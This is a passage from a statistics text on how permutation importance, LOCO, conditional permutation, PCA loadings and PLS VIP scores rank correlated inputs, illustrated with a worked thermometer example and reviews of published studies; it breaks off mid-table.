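Strobl and colleagues also used 12 inputs, all with a variance of 1, but with a different design from the running example. Y was a weighted sum of the inputs plus a little noise. Nicodemus, Malley and colleagues (2010), in *The behaviour of random forest permutation-based variable importance measures under predictor correlation*, repeated the design and calculated each input's correlation with Y. The last column below applies the formula for the best predictor:

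| Inputs | Coefficient | Correlation with the rest of the block | Correlation with Y | Score in the best predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| X1, X2 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.82 | 50 |
| X3 | 2 | 0.9 | 0.80 | 8 |
| X4 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.78 | 0 |
| X5, X6 | −5 | none | −0.36 | 50 |
| X7 | −2 | none | −0.15 | 8 |
| X8 to X12 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

X4 has no effect of its own on Y, yet its correlation with Y is more than twice as strong as that of X5, which has a large effect. X4 is correlated with Y only through X1, X2 and X3. A tree's first split depends on how each input relates to Y on its own, so it doesn't account for whether that relationship comes from other inputs. Strobl and colleagues found that when several candidates were available, trees split first on X3 and X4 more often than on X5 and X6.

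The permutation scores showed the same preference. X1 and X2 scored well above X5 and X6, although all four have equally large coefficients, and X4, whose coefficient is zero, scored above the other inputs with zero coefficients. The inflation was greatest when mtry was low, because X1 and X2 were then often left out of the inputs drawn for a split and X4 could be used in their place.

Nicodemus and colleagues used 2,000 rows, forests of 5,000 trees and mtry values of 1, 3 and 8. With mtry at 1, all the correlated inputs scored higher than independent inputs with coefficients of the same size. As mtry rose to 8, the scores of X3 and X4 fell relative to the four strong inputs, which brought the ranking closer to the coefficients. But correlated inputs still often scored higher than their independent counterparts.

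When no input had any effect on Y, the correlated inputs scored at most about 0.014 higher than the others, which is negligible. Correlation therefore passes importance from inputs that have an effect to inputs correlated with them, but does not create importance when no input has an effect. One exception was a scaled version of the score, divided by its standard error, which favoured correlated inputs even when nothing was relevant.

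### Why the two sets of experiments disagree

Take two inputs with equal coefficients β and correlation c. Each has a covariance with Y of

τ = β(1 + c)

If c rises from 0 to 0.9, τ and β cannot both stay the same. Gregorutti and colleagues held τ fixed, so β fell to about half its original value, and the scores fell with it. Strobl and colleagues compared correlated and independent inputs with the same β, so the correlated inputs had a much larger τ. With the best predictor, both kinds of input would still have had equal scores, but a forest gave the correlated inputs higher scores because τ determines which inputs are chosen for the early splits.

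When a tree splits on one of two correlated inputs, the split also captures the effect of the other, which inflates MDI in Scornet's model. *Mathematical Theory of Collinearity Effects on Machine Learning Variable Importance Measures* (Bladen, Cutler and Wisler, 2025) points to the same effect in permutation importance. In its example, four inputs each have a coefficient of 2. The first two are almost identical and the other two are independent. A tree treats either of the first two as if its coefficient were 4. A linear regression avoids the problem because it estimates all four coefficients together.

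The two designs correspond to different real situations. Adding a sixth thermometer to a tank does not change how the reactor works. Each thermometer's correlation with yield stays the same, so the coefficients have to shrink, which leads to dilution. Temperature and pressure in a sealed tank also rise and fall together, but each could have its own effect on yield. If so, each looks stronger than it is when examined alone, because the two are correlated, and a forest may inflate their scores.

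The same score can be both diluted and inflated. Nicodemus and colleagues found that forest permutation scores lie between the coefficients from regressions on one input at a time and those from a regression on all inputs together. They are diluted compared with the first and inflated compared with the second. For a thermometer in the 12-input example, the corresponding permutation scores are 0.72 on its own and 0.034 in the best predictor. In an actual forest, the thermometer's score relative to B would probably be higher than in the best predictor, so B's lead would be less than 15-fold. A low mtry would move the scores towards those from the one-input regressions, and a high mtry towards those from the all-input regression.

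Whether inflation is an error depends on the purpose. Nicodemus and colleagues point out that neighbouring positions in the genome are often correlated, so a high score for a neighbour can help to locate the variant that matters. Boulesteix, Janitza and colleagues (2014), in *On the term ‘interaction’ and related phrases in the literature*, call this behaviour "not outright wrong", but warn that it will surprise anyone used to regression coefficients. In their example, clean hospital floors go along with well-trained staff, so they can get a high importance for predicting correct diagnoses, although they contribute nothing once the staff's training is known.

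### Removing an input and refitting

As a formula, drop-and-refit importance (LOCO) is

LOCO(X) = (error of the model refitted without X) − (error of the full model)

Some versions shuffle X in the training data instead of deleting it, so that the refitted model has the same number of inputs.

For linear models, Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, derived a result that amounts to

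LOCO(X) = β² × (variance of X that the other inputs cannot predict)

In the 12-input example, the other four thermometers predict about 88% of the variance of A1, leaving 0.124 unexplained. A1's LOCO score is 0.017 × 0.124, or 0.0021. Nothing else in the table predicts B, so B scores 0.25. That is about 118 times A1's score, compared with about 15 times under permutation importance. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) notes that if two inputs are perfect copies, both have a LOCO score of zero even when they predict the outcome well.

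Bladen and colleagues derived closed forms for both scores in a linear model where p inputs share their sources of variation. Each input is the sum of its own source and Δ times every other input's source, so the inputs are independent at Δ = 0 and become identical as Δ approaches 1. They take the square root of the rise in error, which puts the scores on the scale of the coefficients:

√(permutation importance) = β × √(2 × variance of X)

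√(LOCO) = β × (1 − Δ) × √(1 + a)

Here a is the fraction of the lost coefficient that each remaining input absorbs after the refit. Bladen and colleagues conjectured their expression for a and checked it by simulation. It equals the coefficient that each remaining input gets in a regression of the removed input on all the others, as expected for least squares. With three inputs, β = 1 and Δ = 0.5, the pairwise correlations are 0.83 and the two square-root scores are 1.73 and 0.60.

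They also showed that LOCO is proportional to the t-statistic, a coefficient divided by its standard error. Permutation importance therefore behaves like a regression coefficient and shows how sensitive a particular model is to an input, while LOCO behaves like a test of whether the prediction task requires that input. Bladen and colleagues do not recommend one over the other.

To see how far the formulas apply to forests, Bladen and colleagues simulated tables with 3 to 12 equally correlated inputs and 20 to 2,000 rows. The linear models matched the formulas almost perfectly. The forests followed the same general curves, most closely in the larger tables, but with systematic errors. Their permutation scores were clearly too low when the inputs were independent and much closer to the theory when they were correlated. In a table with both kinds of input, this error would make the correlated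 ones look relatively more important, which is what Strobl and colleagues found. Bladen and colleagues did not mix the two kinds in one table, so their simulations do not test this directly. The forests' LOCO scores were too low at weak correlations and too high at strong ones.

Permutation importance and LOCO can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. In *PFI, LOCO and Correlated Features*, Altmann simulated 1,000 rows with four inputs that all had a coefficient of 1, and raised the correlation between two of them from 0 to 0.99. Once the correlation exceeded 0.5, permutation importance in a forest ranked the correlated pair first, with an average rank of about 1.5 against 3.5 for the independent pair. LOCO ranked the independent pair first. At a correlation of 0.99, removing one of the correlated inputs barely changed the forest's error.

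LOCO's main practical drawback is that it requires training a new model for every input. Bénard and colleagues designed Sobol-MDA to avoid this retraining for forests. It keeps the original trees but ignores every split on X, merges the groups that those splits had separated, and recalculates the predictions from the training rows. They proved that, as the amount of data grows, the result converges to the share of the outcome's variance that the model would no longer explain without X.

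### Shuffling within similar rows

Strobl and colleagues proposed a different remedy, conditional permutation importance. Ordinary shuffling breaks the link between X and Y, but it also breaks the links between X and the other inputs. Their version tries to break only the first by exchanging values between rows that are already similar. For each tree, it works as follows:

1. Find the inputs that are correlated with X. Strobl and colleagues used a threshold of 0.2.
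2. Collect all the cut-offs that the tree uses on those inputs, and use them to divide the rows into cells.
3. Shuffle X within each cell, and measure the rise in the out-of-bag error.

For a thermometer, this means exchanging readings only between moments when the other thermometers showed similar temperatures. In the best linear predictor, exact conditional shuffling gives

2 × β² × (variance of X that the other inputs cannot predict)

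which is twice the LOCO score. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) includes a factor of one half in its definition, which removes the difference. The scores for the 12-input example are:

| Score in the best predictor | Each A input | B | Each N input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permutation importance | 0.034 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 0.0042 | 0.50 | 0 |
| LOCO | 0.0021 | 0.25 | 0 |

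In Strobl and colleagues' simulation, conditional shuffling gave X1 and X2 almost the same importance as X5 and X6, which matches their equal coefficients. X3 and X4 lost importance but still scored higher than independent inputs with coefficients of the same size.

Exact conditioning would not have produced that near-tie, because the other correlated inputs predict about 87% of the variance of X1. Its exact conditional score would be 6.6, compared with 50 for X5. The cells probably removed the inflation but were too coarse to reproduce the LOCO ranking. Nicodemus and colleagues grew larger trees, which should give finer cells, and found that X5 and X6 ranked above X1 and X2 when mtry was 3 or 8. The scores also varied a lot, and the method was so slow that they had to run it on 500 of their 2,000 rows.

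Conditioning can also change rankings in real data. Strobl and colleagues predicted whether 310 short protein fragments would bind to a target, using 104 chemical properties. One property, a measure of polarity, rose from 11th place to 7th under conditional shuffling and overtook two others that had ranked 8th and 9th. Those two were correlated with influential properties, while the polarity measure was correlated only with properties that had little influence.

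*xplainfi*, an R package for feature importance, also includes relative feature importance, a general version of permutation importance in which the analyst chooses which inputs to condition on. Choosing none gives ordinary permutation importance, and choosing all the other inputs gives the conditional version (*xplainfi*, 2026). An engineer could, for example, condition only on the other instruments in the tank.

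### Impossible rows

Ordinary shuffling can also create rows that could never occur. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that includes both sex and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy column produces pregnant men, and the importance score then depends partly on what the model predicts for them.

In the original thermometer data, A1 differs from the value predicted from the other four by more than three times the usual spread in about 0.3% of rows. After we shuffle A1, that rises to about 44%. The training data contains almost no rows like these, so the forest's predictions for them are extrapolations.

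To show why this matters for trees, Hooker and Mentch simulated an outcome that depends on x₁ but not on x₂, with a correlation of 0.9 between the two inputs. The training data lie along a diagonal band, from low values of both inputs to high values of both. Shuffling x₂ moves some rows into the empty corners, where one input is high and the other low. A tree's prediction there comes from training rows near one end of the band or the other, depending on which input its splits used. Changing x₂ alone can therefore change the prediction a lot, so x₂ gets a positive importance score even though it has no effect on the outcome.

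A larger simulation had 2,000 rows and ten inputs with coefficients from 0 to 1.5. Five of the inputs had a coefficient of 1, and two of those had a correlation of 0.9. Forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above the other three, and often above an input with a coefficient of 1.2. Linear regression ranked all ten correctly because, if the true relation is linear, a linear fit remains correct for combinations of values that are absent from the data. In forests, more data removed the inflation in importance at weak correlations but only reduced it at strong ones.

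Hooker and Mentch recommend refitting or conditional shuffling instead, since both keep to realistic rows. In their example of hourly bike rentals, temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant after refitting. This does not prove that extrapolation caused the high score, because refitting lowers the score of any input that others can replace, even if the model extrapolates perfectly. Temperature follows the time of year, so other inputs can partly replace it.

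Bénard and colleagues' proof helps to separate the two problems. With unlimited data, the scikit-learn and ranger versions of permutation importance approach the sum of three terms:

- the variance that the model can no longer explain without X, which is the LOCO score;
- the variance that X would contribute if it were independent of the other inputs;
- a term that is zero for independent inputs, grows with correlation, and has no clear interpretation.

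For A1, the three terms are 0.002, 0.017 and 0.015, which add up to the 0.034 calculated earlier. Nearly half of the score comes from the third term, even though the best predictor makes no extrapolation errors. Bénard and colleagues consider the total quite relevant for ranking all influential inputs if the inputs' effects add up without interactions, but misleading for finding a small set that predicts well. Their proof assumes that training data eventually fill the whole space, including the corners, and they describe extrapolation as an additional source of error when this assumption fails.

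*Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) returned to Hooker and Mentch's design and found that permutation scores were inflated in forests but stayed close to those for independent inputs in linear models and neural networks. Restricting the shuffles to realistic values brought the scores closer to the truth. In *TRIP*, Foote and Krizanc (2025) developed a statistical test that detects when extrapolation has made a permutation score unreliable, so an analyst can check a score before replacing it.

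*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) also objects to the conditional remedy. When an input is correlated with many others, few rows are similar on all of them, so the cells must be wide and shuffling within them may still create unrealistic rows. When conditioning does work, it can badly underestimate the importance of inputs that matter, for the same reason that LOCO does. The paper instead proposes measuring how the prediction changes as an input moves across short intervals. This avoids large jumps away from the data, without testing whether another input could take its place.

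## How PCA loadings spread over correlated inputs

The PCA loadings of standardised inputs depend only on the correlations among those inputs. A large block of correlated inputs produces an early component, but that component's weight is spread across the inputs in the block. Whether the block ranks high or low then depends on how the analyst turns loadings into importance scores and how many components they keep.

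### The eigenvalue problem

For standardised inputs, the variance of a weighted sum is

variance = Σ aᵢaⱼrᵢⱼ

Here aᵢ is the weight of input i, rᵢⱼ is the correlation between inputs i and j, and the sum runs over every combination of i and j, including each input with itself. Jolliffe and Cadima show that maximising this variance, with squared weights that sum to one, leads to one equation for each of the p inputs:

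rᵢ₁a₁ + rᵢ₂a₂ + … + rᵢₚaₚ = λaᵢ

Weights that satisfy all p equations form an eigenvector of the correlation matrix, and λ is the matching eigenvalue, which equals the component's variance. The left-hand side of equation i is the covariance between input i and the component, so the input's loading is proportional to that covariance.

There are p such solutions, one for each component, and the first component has the largest eigenvalue. The eigenvalues add up to p because each of the p standardised inputs has a variance of 1. Reversing the sign of every loading in a component gives an equally valid solution, so rankings use absolute or squared loadings.

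### One correlated block

Suppose m inputs all have correlation ρ with one another and are uncorrelated with everything else. If they all have the same loading a, the equation for each of them becomes

a + (m − 1)ρa = λa

so the component's variance is

λ = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

The squares of the m loadings must sum to one, so each loading is 1/√m. The block also has m − 1 smaller components, each with variance 1 − ρ. The loadings in each one sum to zero, so these components describe differences between the block's inputs.

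In the 12-input example, with its thermometers (A1 to A5), acidity reading (B) and irrelevant gauges (N1 to N6), the components are:

| Component | Inputs involved | Variance | Share of total variance | Loading of each input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | N1 to N6 | 5.5 | 45.8% | 0.41 |
| 2 | A1 to A5 | 4.6 | 38.3% | 0.45 |
| 3 | B | 1.0 | 8.3% | 1.00 |
| 4 to 12 | Differences within the blocks | 0.1 each | 0.8% each | Not unique |

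The N component comes first because the N block has one more input than the A block. A sixth thermometer would make the two variances equal, and any mixture of the two components would then be an equally good first component. With a seventh, the A component would have a variance of 6.4 and come first. Adding thermometers therefore raises the A component's rank in PCA but lowers each thermometer's permutation importance.

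An input can have a small loading and still be almost perfectly correlated with the component. For standardised inputs, this correlation is the loading multiplied by √λ. Each gauge has a loading of 0.41 but a correlation of 0.96 with the N component, so a single gauge accounts for 92% of that component's variance.

In real data, blocks of correlated inputs can also be correlated with each other. Jolliffe's textbook *Principal Component Analysis* (2002) has an example with the strength of reflexes at ten sites on the body, six on the arms and four on the legs, measured in 143 people. The average correlation is 0.68 among the arm sites and 0.57 among the leg sites, so the block formula predicts variances of 4.4 and 2.7 for the first two components. Their actual variances are 5.2 and 2.0, because arm and leg reflexes are correlated and the first component combines both. Its loadings are 0.3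 to 0.4 for the arm sites and 0.2 to 0.3 for the leg sites. A ranking based on this component would favour the arms, partly because the data include more arm sites.

### From loadings to a ranking

The simplest ranking uses the absolute loadings of the first component. Other scores add up absolute or squared loadings over several components, sometimes after multiplying them by each component's variance. In the 12-input example, these choices give very different results:

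| Score | Components kept | Each A input | B | Each N input |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Absolute loading | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Sum of absolute loadings | 2 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Sum of absolute loadings | 3 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Sum of squared loadings | 3 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Absolute loadings × variance | 3 | 2.06 | 1.00 | 2.25 |
| Squared loadings × variance | 2 | 0.920 | 0 | 0.917 |
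| Squared loadings × variance | 3 | 0.920 | 1.00 | 0.917 |
| Squared loadings × variance | 12 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With three components, weighting the absolute loadings by variance ranks the N inputs first, then the A inputs, then B. Squaring the loadings before weighting them reverses this order, because squaring lowers the scores of inputs that share a component's weight more than taking absolute values does. Each input in a block of m has a squared loading of 1/m, which almost cancels the block's larger variance.

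The score based on squared loadings and variance is the share of an input's own variance that the retained components reproduce. The first two components reproduce none of B's variance, so B scores 0. The third component is B itself, so keeping it raises B's score to 1, the maximum. If the analyst keeps all 12 components, they reproduce every input perfectly, so all inputs tie with a score of 1.

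Convention usually determines how many components are kept. Jolliffe and Cadima describe keeping enough to explain 70% of the total variance as a common but subjective choice. In the example, a threshold of 70% or 80% keeps two components and ranks B last, while a threshold of 90% keeps three and ranks B first, even though the data are the same.

### Loading-based rankings in two studies from 2026

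KM and Jain (2026) used this kind of score in *Identifying Representational Biases in Datasets Using PCA* to study which people PCA represents badly. Their algorithm splits a table's rows into two groups so that a shared PCA reconstructs one much less accurately than the other. They then calculate each feature's variance-weighted squared loadings separately for the two groups, typically keeping enough components to explain 80% of the variance, and look for features whose scores differ between the groups.

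In data on student dropout, the main differences involved features of the institution and the course of study, which KM and Jain interpret as proxies for socioeconomic disadvantage. Gender played a smaller part. The score suits this purpose because the question is what PCA preserves, not what predicts dropout. However, KM and Jain rescaled the features to 0–1 instead of standardising them, so a feature's spread on that scale also affects its score.

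Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining*, used almost the same score to choose inputs for a predictor. They calculated 84 features from the vibrations of a milling machine to classify the wear of its cutting tool as incipient, normal or severe. They standardised the features and kept enough components to explain more than 95% of the variance.

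With a threshold that high, the 84 scores must have a mean above 0.95 out of a maximum of 1, so they cannot differ much on average. The ranking depends on how much of each feature falls in the discarded components, which together hold less than 5% of the variance. A feature can score well because it has many near-copies, or because it is unrelated to the others and has its own component, as B does.

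Even so, the ranking worked well in their main test. A neural network using the three features with the highest loading scores recognised 87% of incipient wear cases, compared with 45% for the three with the highest impurity importance in a random forest. With ten features, the figures were 99% and 80%. Chen and colleagues treat this gap as an observation about one dataset, since PCA does not use the wear labels.

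The test was also easy. The training and test data came from the same three tools, and each test split contained only about 15 cases of incipient wear. When Chen and colleagues tested the method on tools absent from the training data, its average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) fell from about 98% to 56%. The results are therefore weak evidence that loadings would pick good predictors elsewhere.

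### Why variance is a poor guide to prediction

In the 12-input example, the N component has the largest variance but doesn't help predict Y, while B holds only 8.3% of the inputs' variance but accounts for a quarter of Y's. Regressing Y on the first two components explains 39% of its variance, and adding the third raises this to 64%. Leaving out the third component also changes B's regression coefficient from 0.5 to zero, while the thermometers' coefficients stay the same. A ranking based on PCA regression can therefore miss an important input completely, even though the regression uses the outcome.

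Statisticians have long disagreed about how much this matters in practice. Jolliffe (1982), in *A Note on the Use of Principal Components in Regression*, objected to the growing habit of discarding components just because their variance was small. Mosteller and Tukey had defended the habit on the grounds that nature is "tricky, but not downright mean". Jolliffe replied with four examples in which low-variance components were important:

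- In a chemical engineering problem with nine inputs, the eighth component helped to predict the outcome although it held only 0.06% of the inputs' variance.
- In a study of when the monsoon begins, the last of ten components was the third most important predictor, with less than 1% of the variance.
- In an economic dataset with six inputs, the fourth and fifth components belonged in the regression with 0.25% and 0.04% of the variance.
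- At Cardiff Airport, the last component was by far the best predictor of the height of the cloud base, with 0.4% of the variance.

In the airport example, two of the inputs were the air temperature and the dew point, which is the temperature at which the air would be saturated with water vapour. They usually rise and fall together, so their sum has a large variance and their difference a small one. But the difference measures how dry the air is, and cloud height depends on that.

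With only temperature and dew point in the table, both inputs have an absolute loading of 0.71 in both components. Their loadings have the same sign in the sum and opposite signs in the difference. Ranking the inputs by absolute or squared loadings therefore gives the same result for the useful component and the nearly useless one.

Jolliffe suspected that low-variance components often matter, but four examples cannot show how often. In the two best-known earlier examples, by Kendall and Jeffers, the original analyses had found only high-variance components important. The safest approach, which Jolliffe attributes to the method's early proponents, is to test each component's relation to the outcome before deciding whether to discard it. PLS uses that relation to choose its weights.

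### Why loadings can misrepresent a component

Analysts often interpret a component using only the inputs with the largest loadings, which can be misleading even when they only want to describe the component.

Cadima (1992), in *Topics in descriptive Principal Component Analysis*, gives an example with 20 soil samples and four unstandardised measurements. In the second component, clay content has a loading of 0.945, so the component looks like a measure of clay. Yet its correlation with clay content is only 0.68. Clay content is more strongly correlated with the first component (0.74), where its loading is just 0.294. The discrepancy follows from the general formula:

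correlation = loading × (standard deviation of the component) / (standard deviation of the input)

The first component varies much more than the second, so a smaller loading on the first can produce a higher correlation. If the inputs are standardised, loadings and correlations put them in the same order within any one component, but loadings from different components are still not comparable. In the 12-input example, B's loading in its component is more than twice a gauge's loading in the N component, although the correlations are 1.00 and 0.96.

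Correlated inputs also cause a problem when an analyst describes a component using only a few of them. Cadima and Jolliffe (1995) demonstrated this with the food spending of 12 groups of French families, an example that also appears in Jolliffe's textbook. The second component's largest loadings are 0.63 for milk, 0.58 for bread and 0.41 for vegetables. The sum of these three inputs, weighted by their loadings, has a correlation of only 0.77 with the component, so total spending on the three foods describes it imperfectly.

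Regressing the component on the same three foods raises the correlation to 0.96 and makes the weight for vegetables negative. The component is therefore better described as spending on bread and milk relative to vegetables. The sign changes because the three foods are correlated with one another and with the four that the analyst left out, so dropping those four changes the remaining weights.

Choosing the inputs with the largest loadings can also select the wrong ones. Bread has the second-largest loading in the third component, at 0.40, but the three foods that best reproduce this component are fruit, poultry and wine, which together reach a correlation of 0.975. Simply keeping the loadings of these three foods and bread gives a correlation of only 0.773.

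These food data were not standardised, which makes the effect larger, but Cadima notes that correlations between inputs can cause similar surprises after standardising. Looking at each input's correlation with the component does not solve the problem either, because it does not show what an input adds to the others in the set. The remedy is to regress the component on the chosen inputs and check how well they reproduce it.

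### Rotation and sparse PCA

Rotation is meant to make components easier to interpret. After choosing how many components to keep, the analyst replaces them with new combinations of them that together explain the same total variance. The best-known method, varimax, makes the loadings as close as possible to either 0 or 1.

Varimax can help when PCA mixes two blocks of inputs. If the example had six thermometers and six gauges, the first component might give all 12 a loading of 0.29. Varimax would separate the thermometers from the gauges. It would not change how much of each input's variance the retained components reproduce, so the ranking by variance-weighted squared loadings would stay the same. A ranking by the first component alone could change completely.

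Rotation rarely makes loadings exactly zero. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* (Guerra-Urzola, Van Deun and colleagues, 2021) points out that analysts usually ignore the small loadings, and some software does not print them. This brings back the problem that Cadima and Jolliffe identified.

Sparse PCA sets some loadings to exactly zero as part of the calculation. SCoTLASS, a method described in Jolliffe's textbook, limits the sum of the absolute loadings in each component to a value t. With p inputs, setting t to √p or more gives ordinary PCA, and setting it to 1 leaves one input per component. The simpler components explain less variance. In data on autumn sea temperatures in the Mediterranean, two SCoTLASS components explained 70.5% of the variance, compared with 78.2% for two ordinary ones.

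Other versions of sparse PCA limit the number of non-zero loadings directly. If a component in the 12-input example may use only three inputs, any three gauges give a variance of 2.8, and so do any three thermometers. The N block no longer benefits from its size, and 30 sets of three inputs tie for first place. In a real table, sampling noise would break the tie, so a zero loading for N5 would not mean that N5 mattered less than the gauges with non-zero loadings.

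The meaning of a zero also depends on the method. In ordinary PCA, the same numbers, apart from a change of scale, describe both how to calculate a component and how strongly each input is related to it. Guerra-Urzola and colleagues explain that this is no longer true once a method forces some of the numbers to be zero. Methods with sparse weights simplify how a component is calculated, so they could use A1 alone to represent the tank's temperature and give the other thermometers zero, because those readings add little. Methods with sparse loadings simplify the description of how inputs relate to components, so they could keep all five thermometers, which all follow the same temperature. Based on simulations and two real datasets, Guerra-Urzola and colleagues recommend sparse loadings for exploring the structure of data and sparse weights for summarising it.

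## How PLS weights, coefficients and VIP scores spread over correlated inputs

PLS uses the outcome, which PCA ignores, so it gives the six irrelevant gauges in the 12-input example no weight. That leaves the five thermometers (A1 to A5) and the acidity reading (B). Which of them ranks first depends on how many components the analyst keeps and which score they use.

### The algorithm for one outcome

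With standardised inputs and a single outcome, PLS repeats five steps:

1. Calculate the covariance of each input with Y.
2. Divide these covariances by the square root of the sum of their squares. The results are the component's weights.
3. For each row, multiply the inputs by their weights and add them up. The total is the row's score on the component.
4. Regress Y on the score and keep the slope.
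5. Subtract from Y, and from every input, the part that the score predicts. Return to step 1 with what is left.

Wold, Dunn and colleagues (1984) described PLS as working in rounds, using the residuals of one round as the outcome of the next. They also noted that PLS is equivalent to the conjugate gradient method, which solves systems of linear equations step by step.

In the example, the covariances with Y are 0.6 for each thermometer, 0.5 for B and zero for each gauge. Their squares add up to 2.05. Dividing each covariance by the square root of this sum, 1.43, gives first weights of 0.42 for each thermometer and 0.35 for B. The score has a variance of 4.16, and regressing Y on it gives a slope of 0.344. Multiplying the weights by this slope gives regression coefficients of 0.144 for each thermometer and 0.120 for B. The model explains 49% of the variance of Y.

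The remaining part of Y has a covariance of −0.063 with each thermometer and 0.380 with B. The first component therefore gave slightly too much weight to temperature and far too little to acidity. The second component corrects this with weights of −0.16 for each thermometer and 0.94 for B. Together the two components explain 64% of the variance, and the coefficients become 0.130 for each thermometer and 0.500 for B. Ordinary least squares, which minimises the squared error without shrinkage, gives the same coefficients, so a third component would add nothing.

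### What the first weights leave out

An input's weight on the first component is its covariance with Y divided by a number that is the same for all inputs. The correlations among the inputs do not enter the calculation. If an engineer installs a sixth thermometer, all the weights shrink a little because their squares must still sum to one, but each thermometer's weight remains 1.2 times B's, as it would with 50 thermometers.

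With permutation importance, by contrast, adding a second thermometer was enough to rank B first. Part of this difference comes from the score rather than the model. In the one-component PLS model, shuffling one thermometer's readings raises the average squared error by 0.023, while shuffling B raises it by 0.120. So the same fitted model ranks a thermometer first by its weights and coefficients, but B first by permutation importance.

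Ranking standardised inputs by their first PLS weight gives the same order as ranking them by their individual correlations with Y, so it has the same weaknesses. *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings* (2025) criticises SIS, a popular screening method, for relying on these correlations, which can mislead when inputs are correlated. An input with no effect of its own gets a large weight if it is strongly correlated with one that has an effect. An input that helps only by cancelling noise in another gets a first weight of zero and can contribute only through later components.

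### VIP scores and the reversal

A VIP score combines an input's weights from all the components in the model:

VIP(X) = √(p × Σ Rₖwₖ² / Σ Rₖ)

Here p is the number of inputs, wₖ is the input's weight in component k, and Rₖ is the share of the variance of Y that component k explains. Both sums run over the components. The squared weights in each component sum to 1, so the squared VIP scores of all the inputs sum to p and average 1.

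Dividing an input's squared VIP score by p gives its share of the total. In the Singapore study, for example, air passenger arrivals had a VIP score of 2.917. The square is 8.5, so with about seventy indicators its share was roughly 12%.

With one component, the formula reduces to √p times the absolute weight, so each thermometer scores 1.45 and B scores 1.21. With two components, the formula counts the first and second in the ratio 49.3 to 14.9. The second component is mostly B, so B's score rises to 1.89 and each thermometer's falls to 1.30. Adding the second component therefore reverses the ranking, even though the data are unchanged and noise-free.

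The reversal applies only to individual inputs. Together, the five thermometers account for 88% of the squared VIP total with one component and 70% with two, so adding up the squared scores for temperature and for acidity ranks temperature higher both times.

How far VIP dilutes a correlated block also depends on the number of components. The table repeats the calculation with different numbers of thermometers, keeping B and the six gauges:

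| Thermometers in the table | One component: each thermometer | One component: B | Two components: each thermometer | Two components: B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2.17 | 1.81 | 2.17 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 1.83 | 1.52 | 1.78 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.37 | 1.55 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.45 | 1.21 | 1.30 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 1.26 | 1.05 | 1.07 | 2.37 |

With a single thermometer, one component already gives the least-squares solution, so there is no second one. In two-component models, B's VIP exceeds a thermometer's once there are three thermometers, whereas its permutation importance does so with two. The gap in VIP also grows more slowly as thermometers are added. With five, B's squared VIP is about twice a thermometer's, while its permutation importance in the best predictor is 15 times as high. This is because VIP still reflects the first component, in which near-copies all score well, even after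 the coefficients have reached the least-squares solution.

When a PLS model predicts several outcomes, each VIP score summarises a feature's importance across all of them. *DSC curve fingerprints directly encode mechanical properties of aluminum alloys* fitted one set of components to three mechanical properties, so its VIP scores show which temperatures help to predict the three jointly. A temperature that mattered a lot for one property and not at all for the other two could score below one that mattered moderately for all three.

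### Why two components are enough here

Druilhet and Mom (2004), in *PLS regression*, use an older result by Helland to show when PLS reaches least squares. Write s for the list of covariances with Y, and S for the correlation matrix of the inputs. With q components, the PLS coefficients are always a combination of the lists

s, Ss, S²s, …, Sᵠ⁻¹s

where multiplying by S replaces each entry with a sum of all the entries, weighted by the correlations. As soon as the next list in the sequence is a combination of the earlier ones, PLS has reached the least-squares solution.

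In the example, s is 0.6 for each thermometer and 0.5 for B. Multiplying by S multiplies each thermometer entry by 4.6 and leaves B's entry unchanged, so Ss is 2.76 for each thermometer and 0.5 for B. Multiplying by S again gives 12.7 and 0.5. Two numbers, one for the thermometers and one for B, describe every list in the sequence, so the third list is a combination of the first two.

The factors 4.6 and 1 are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix that gave the variances of the second and third PCA components. *Relation between PLS and OLS regression in terms of the eigenvalue distribution* (del Val, Berrendero and Suárez, 2023) gives the general rule that PLS needs one component for each distinct eigenvalue in whose directions the least-squares solution is not zero. The gauges' eigenvalue of 5.5 does not count because the gauges have no relation to Y. The eigenvalue of 0.1, which belongs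 to differences between thermometers or between gauges, does not count either, because the thermometers all have the same coefficient. PCA regression needed three components to reach the same solution.

In a real table of 200 rows, chance would make the five thermometers' covariances slightly unequal and give the gauges covariances of about 0.07, positive or negative. PLS would then need up to 12 components to match the least-squares fit, but that fit would be too noisy to be worth matching. The standard error of a thermometer's least-squares coefficient would be about 0.12, nearly as large as the true coefficient of 0.13. About one in seven of these coefficients would be negative, and chance would determine how the thermometers ranked among themselves. Analysts therefore usually use fewer components and choose the number by cross-validation, which means fitting the model on some of the rows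 and measuring its error on the rest.

### Shrinkage towards high-variance directions

Stopping early changes the coefficients in a systematic way. Frank and Friedman compared PLS with other methods for correlated inputs in *Statistical View of Chemometrics Regression Tools* (1993). They described each method by the quantity that its weighted sums maximise, subject to squared weights that sum to one. The last two columns below describe the first weighted sum each method finds in the 12-input example:

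| Method | Quantity to maximise | Variance | Squared correlation with Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Least squares | Squared correlation with Y | 1.9 | 0.64 |
| PLS | Squared correlation with Y × variance | 4.2 | 0.49 |
| PCA regression | Variance | 5.5 | 0 |

The product in the PLS row is the squared covariance with Y. PLS maximises this product, so its component can have a lower correlation with Y than the least-squares fit if it has more variance. This favours the thermometers as a group but does not change the ratio of any two inputs' weights.

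Frank and Friedman argued that PLS, PCA regression and ridge regression are "quite similar", because all three push the coefficients away from directions in which the inputs vary little. Ridge regression does this by adding a constant to every diagonal entry of the inputs' covariance matrix before solving for the coefficients. In the example, each method's coefficients can be compared with those of least squares:

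| Model | Thermometer coefficient | As a multiple of least squares | B's coefficient | As a multiple of least squares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
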